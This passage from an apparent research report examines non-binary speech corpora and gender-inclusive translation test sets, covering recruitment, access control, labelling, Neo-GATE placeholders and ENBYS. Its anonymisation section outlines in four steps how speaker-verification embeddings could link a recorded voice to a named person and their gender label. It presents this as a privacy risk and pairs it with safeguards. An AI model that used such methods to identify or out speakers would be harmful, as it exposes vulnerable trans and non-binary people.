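The cases only partly support the idea that engagement is slow. Two Facebook posts and some personal contacts were enough to recruit the Palette's speakers. A lack of money and staff probably limited these projects at least as much as a lack of trust did, since two of them were master's theses and the third was apparently part of a doctorate. Fees for the Palette's speakers came to $1,000, plus parking. At the same rate, fees for 126 speakers would come to $6,300, not counting staff and studio time, an amount a large technology company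 could easily afford.

Recruiting the speakers would be harder. The Palette's call recruited seven non-binary speakers, so reaching 126 that way would take 18 similar campaigns. A call aimed at non-binary people would recruit more, but it would still run out of new people to reach through one city's networks.

A study's scientific requirements can also exclude trans and non-binary speakers. About 65% of the people who replied to Dolquist were not cisgender, compared with half of those he recorded. One likely reason is that he required speakers to have grown up locally, to keep their accents similar. He invited trans and non-binary people who didn't meet this requirement to join a later part of the study instead. A speech recognition corpus could drop the requirement, because it needs a variety of accents.

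In such a small community, the researcher may know the participants or be one of them. Dolquist, a trans man, acknowledges that this closeness can bias his research. Hope reran the analysis without the recordings of the author's own voice, and only 4 of 90 correlations changed in statistical significance. But being an insider probably helped both researchers recruit. The trans and non-binary people whom Rincón and colleagues interviewed about voice assistants often distrusted developers, and a company would have to overcome that distrust to recruit participants.

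### Access and autonomy

AI researchers value open data because others can check and reuse it. Speakers may want a say in who uses their voice and for what, but they lose most of that control once a recording is public. The three collections handle this conflict differently.

Anyone who wants to use MAGES has to meet its creator and explain their plans, a rule intended to "honor the vulnerability and safety of this community". TMASC users have to register and enter a password, but this is to keep track of research based on the corpus. The Palette is free to download. Its stated purpose is clinical, and Sheppard and colleagues prohibit using it to train or test AI, but there is no technical barrier to doing so.

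Open access can be compatible with autonomy. The Palette's speakers consented to open sharing, and some trans people may be glad to let strangers learn from their voices. A gatekeeper who later denied those strangers access would override the speakers' decision.

People can only consent to uses they can imagine. TMASC's speakers recorded themselves in 2017, and software can now copy a voice from about ten seconds of speech, which is less than it takes to read the fable. A speaker's voice or gender label may also have changed since the recording, or they may no longer want to share it. The holder of a restricted corpus can delete a recording and ask its users to do the same, but the holder of an open corpus can't ask everyone because nobody knows who has a copy.

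### Fixed categories and fluid identities

Developers usually want one gender label per speaker, but one speaker in the Palette wrote "Part gay man part badass dyke aka non-binary", and another wrote "Cisgender man but idk". Sheppard and colleagues argue that short lists of mutually exclusive options misrepresent such speakers and may discourage them from taking part.

Free text avoids this, but someone else then has to sort the answers into categories, and two readers can sort the same answers differently. In the Palette's published list, ten of the 20 speakers describe themselves as trans, non-binary or both, while Sheppard and colleagues report 45%, which is nine people.

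The Delaware recordings are a clearer example. *Nonbinary American English speakers encode gender in vowel acoustics* (Hope, Ward and Lilley, 2023) identifies 13 of the 16 speakers as non-binary, while the dissertation divides the same 16 into eight non-binary, four transfeminine and four transmasculine speakers. If all eight are among the 13, the other five are people the dissertation lists as transfeminine or transmasculine. Neither count is wrong, but an error rate for "non-binary speakers" could change depending on which one a researcher used.

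In the survey for those recordings, after a tick-all-that-apply question and a free-text one, people also rated how far their gender identity was female, male and something else. Each rating had a separate scale from 0 to 100, and the three didn't have to add up to 100. Three more scales covered gender expression. A developer could check whether error rates rise with the "something else" score, without deciding who counts as non-binary.

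This needs a varied sample, but most of the speakers gave high "something else" scores, so there was little difference between them to study. With 14 speakers, a correlation also has to be stronger than about 0.53 to be statistically significant. The scales would be more useful in a large corpus where cisgender people answered them too.

Sheppard and colleagues accept that some uses require categories but doubt that strict ones are needed for gender, given how much voices vary. That may be true for training, but anyone testing whether software fails non-binary people has to identify them somehow, by a category or a scale.

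### Why a voice is hard to anonymise

To anonymise a written survey, a researcher can remove names and other identifying details. In a recording, the sound of the voice is itself an identifying detail. Speaker verification software could link it to a name in a few steps:

1. Someone finds speech by a named person, for instance in an online video.
2. The software converts it into an embedding, the list of numbers that describes a voice.
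3. It does the same for every speaker in the corpus and calculates how similar each one is to the named person.
4. If one speaker scores far above the others, that is probably the same person, and the corpus then provides their gender label.

This works less well for people who have changed their voice a lot, as the voice teachers' experiment showed, and it is unreliable if the person isn't in the corpus. But with only 14 or 20 speakers, there are few candidates to rule out. The Palette's published table also gives each speaker's gender description, age and ethnicity, and age and gender description alone are enough to tell all 20 apart. Someone who knows one of the speakers might be able to identify them from the table, without software.

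TMASC's questionnaire covered testosterone use, chest binding, sexual orientation and sex assigned at birth, so a listener who recognises a speaker's voice and can look up their answers could learn much more than their gender. Wong stored contact details separately from the rest of the data, which protects participants if someone steals the corpus files, but doesn't stop a listener from recognising a voice.

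Francis and colleagues mention anonymisation techniques as one safeguard. Software can alter a recording until verification systems no longer recognise the speaker, but this may remove what made the recording valuable by moving an unusual voice closer to a typical male or female one. A low error rate on the altered version would then show only that the recogniser can handle typical voices. Altered recordings would be better suited to studying word choice, or intonation patterns that survive the process.

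### What people could do with labelled recordings

Labelling voices as queer could out the speakers. A developer could also use the labels to train a classifier that guesses whether a stranger is trans, non-binary or gay. Sheppard and colleagues see this as a reason to be cautious about labelling queer voices.

Such a classifier would do harm even if it worked badly. Suppose it flags 90% of non-binary people and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Among 100,000 people at the Canadian census rate, 140 would be non-binary:

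non-binary people flagged = 0.90 × 140 = 126
other people flagged = 0.10 × 99,860 = 9,986

Only about one in 80 flagged people would be non-binary. An employer or police force that trusted the result would identify most of the non-binary people and wrongly suspect thousands of others.

A third risk is that someone could clone a speaker's voice to impersonate them, or to use in a product or joke that the speaker would hate. Francis and colleagues point out that software for detecting fake audio often fails on data unlike what it was trained on. If its training data includes few gender-expansive voices, it might be worse at detecting clones of them.

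It remains unclear how likely all this is. Sheppard and colleagues list past harms, including the use of location data to target providers of trans healthcare and software that predicts sexual orientation from photographs of faces. None of these harms involved a speech corpus, but the danger is still plausible because the same methods work on voices.

### Remedies

Controlled access of the kind MAGES uses is the most direct safeguard. It stops casual misuse, and researchers have still been able to use the corpus for speech synthesis. But it depends on one person, who may change jobs, become too busy or misjudge an applicant. A small committee that includes some of the speakers would be more durable. Francis and colleagues also suggest secure repositories. A repository could run a developer's software on the recordings and return only average error rates, without releasing any audio. Companies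 might refuse to hand over their models, but they could let the repository use them through the same online interface as their customers.

Evaluation-only licences, such as those of Fair-Speech and Casual Conversations v2, allow testing but not training. This keeps the test fair, because a system does unusually well on recordings it was trained on. But outsiders can rarely check whether a company has complied, since most companies don't disclose their training data. A ban on training also may not cover voice cloning, because the systems tested with MAGES copied each voice from a short sample without any training on it. A licence for sensitive voices should separately forbid cloning, identifying speakers and building gender classifiers.

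Free-text gender questions are easy to ask, but an unusual answer can reveal who wrote it. A corpus's public release could include only broad gender groups, with the original wording available to approved researchers. Speakers could choose their own group from a list after writing their answer, so researchers wouldn't have to guess.

**Paid community recruitment** worked for the Palette, but its goal was modest, so it is a weak test of the method. Meta also paid the speakers in Fair-Speech and got too few non-binary recordings to report, so payment alone isn't enough. Cash is safer for people who aren't out, because no bank transfer links their name to a study of trans voices. An online project can't pay in cash, so it would have to keep payment records separate from the recordings.

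### One Italian reference for any set of forms

Translation data raises few of these privacy problems because it doesn't require anyone's voice. Piergentili's team released Neo-GATE under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit, and FBK, the Italian research institute behind it, offers mGeNTE on the same terms. The difficulty with text is the number of competing forms.

Piergentili and colleagues avoided choosing between them by leaving the forms blank. They started from the GATE test set and dropped two sentences with no gendered words. In the remaining 841, a linguist replaced each of the 2,479 gendered elements with one of 29 placeholders. The placeholders replace only the endings of nouns and adjectives, but they replace articles, prepositions and other short words entirely, partly because forms such as *il* and *la* ("the") have no common stem.

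| Placeholder | Meaning | Asterisk | Schwa |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | "the", singular | l\* | lə |
| DARTP | "the", plural | l\* | lɜ |
| PREPDIS | "of the", singular | dell\* | dellə |
| POSS1P | "my", plural | mi\* | miɜ |
| ENDS | singular ending | \* | ə |
| ENDP | plural ending | \* | ɜ |

The reference for "The student was worried about going off topic" is *DARTS student-ENDS era preoccupat-ENDS di andare fuori tema* (hyphens added for clarity). A short program replaces DARTS and ENDS with the chosen forms, so the sentence begins *L\* student\* era preoccupat\** or *Lə studentə era preoccupatə*. To test a new set of forms, a user fills in a 29-row table once, without retranslating the 841 sentences. For example, someone who writes the plural "the" as *ɜ* instead of *lɜ* only needs to change one row.

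Short words such as articles need an extra check, since a sentence may contain several of them. Each article therefore has an anchor, which gives the stem of its noun and the distance between the two words. In the example, the scoring program accepts *l\** only if a word beginning with *student* follows immediately. This prevents false matches, but it can also reject a good translation. If a system added an adjective and wrote *l\* giovane student\** ("the young student"), the correct article would not count.

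To check the annotation, a second linguist independently redid 15% of the sentences. Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between the two linguists was 0.94, where 1 is perfect, and the few differences were oversights. Both linguists were members of the team, so the figure shows that people who know the project apply its rules consistently. Outsiders might agree less. The figure also doesn't measure whether non-binary Italians would write the resulting forms.

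Much of the expert work went into decisions that an ordinary annotator couldn't make. No published guide covered every Italian word that changes with gender, so the team worked out the missing forms by analogy with known ones. Each new language would need its own placeholders and rules, and German would need more of them for articles, which also change with grammatical case. The method works only for forms that fit the existing stems. If a community used a different stem for "director", or preferred to rephrase the sentence, someone would have to edit the references by hand.

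### Parliamentary sentences in three languages

*ENBYS*, short for Europarl Non-BinarY Sentences, instead writes out the non-binary forms. Its English, French and Polish sentences come from Europarl, which already pairs parliamentary speeches with their translations. *Presenting ENBYS The Europarl Non-BinarY Sentences* turns them into sets of sentences that differ only in the gender of one main person, so a tester can tell whether a change of gender caused a translation error.

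Polish has a neuter gender, which French lacks, and some non-binary people use it for themselves. "I was tired" is *byłem zmęczony* for a man, *byłam zmęczona* for a woman and *byłom zmęczone* in the neuter. The dataset covers existing forms like these as well as combined endings and new words.

*ENBYS* concentrates on singular forms, so it complements GeNTE well, whose open sentences mostly concern groups. It also covers translation between French and Polish. Singular "they" isn't available in that pair because neither language is English, so a system has to convert the forms one community uses directly into those of another. Because the forms are written out, adding another French pronoun means producing new versions of the sentences.

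### Can synthetic data fill the gap?

Text is well suited to synthetic data because its author can decide the correct answer. If a sentence introduces Alex as someone who uses *xe*, then *xe* is right in the next sentence, and no real person has to confirm it. Sheppard and colleagues similarly note that researchers can build text datasets from templates but have to recruit and record people for speech.

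Several existing test sets, including the one by Hackenbuchner and colleagues, rely on this. Placeholders would let developers generate training data on a much larger scale.

The output still needs checking. In many of the inclusive pairs by Jourdan and colleagues, the English doesn't indicate that the translation should be inclusive, and a template repeats such a mistake every time someone uses it. Language models can write more varied sentences, but the best model in the Italian tests often put the schwa on the wrong words, and a system trained on its output would learn to do the same. Synthetic text also tends to be tidier than real writing, in which people mix forms, make mistakes and switch pronouns. A few hundred sentences by non-binary writers would help test whether a system trained on synthetic text can handle such writing.

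Voices are harder to label because a synthetic voice has no gender identity, so any label describes how it sounds to listeners. That would bring back the perceived-gender labels that self-identification was supposed to replace.

One could instead clone the voices of real non-binary speakers, but a thousand clips generated from MAGES would still represent only 14 people. Cloning also introduces its own faults, so if a speech recogniser mistranscribed a clip, a tester couldn't tell whether the original voice or the cloning had caused the error.

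Altering real recordings is more promising for some purposes. Most of the Palette's speakers with lower voices also sounded as if they had longer vocal tracts, which made it hard to separate the effects of pitch and apparent vocal tract length. Dolquist therefore used software to raise or lower each by 10%, giving four altered types of recording besides the original. A developer could test a speech recogniser on similarly altered recordings to find out which change increases its errors. The results would give some indication of the recogniser's sensitivity to pitch or resonance, but not of how often it fails for non-binary people, who also differ in accent, intonation and much else.

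Synthetic voices could be most useful for speech translation. To train a system to follow a gender tag instead of the speaker's voice, developers need to pair each style of translation with every kind of voice. With synthetic speech, they could generate the same English sentence in as many voices as they need.
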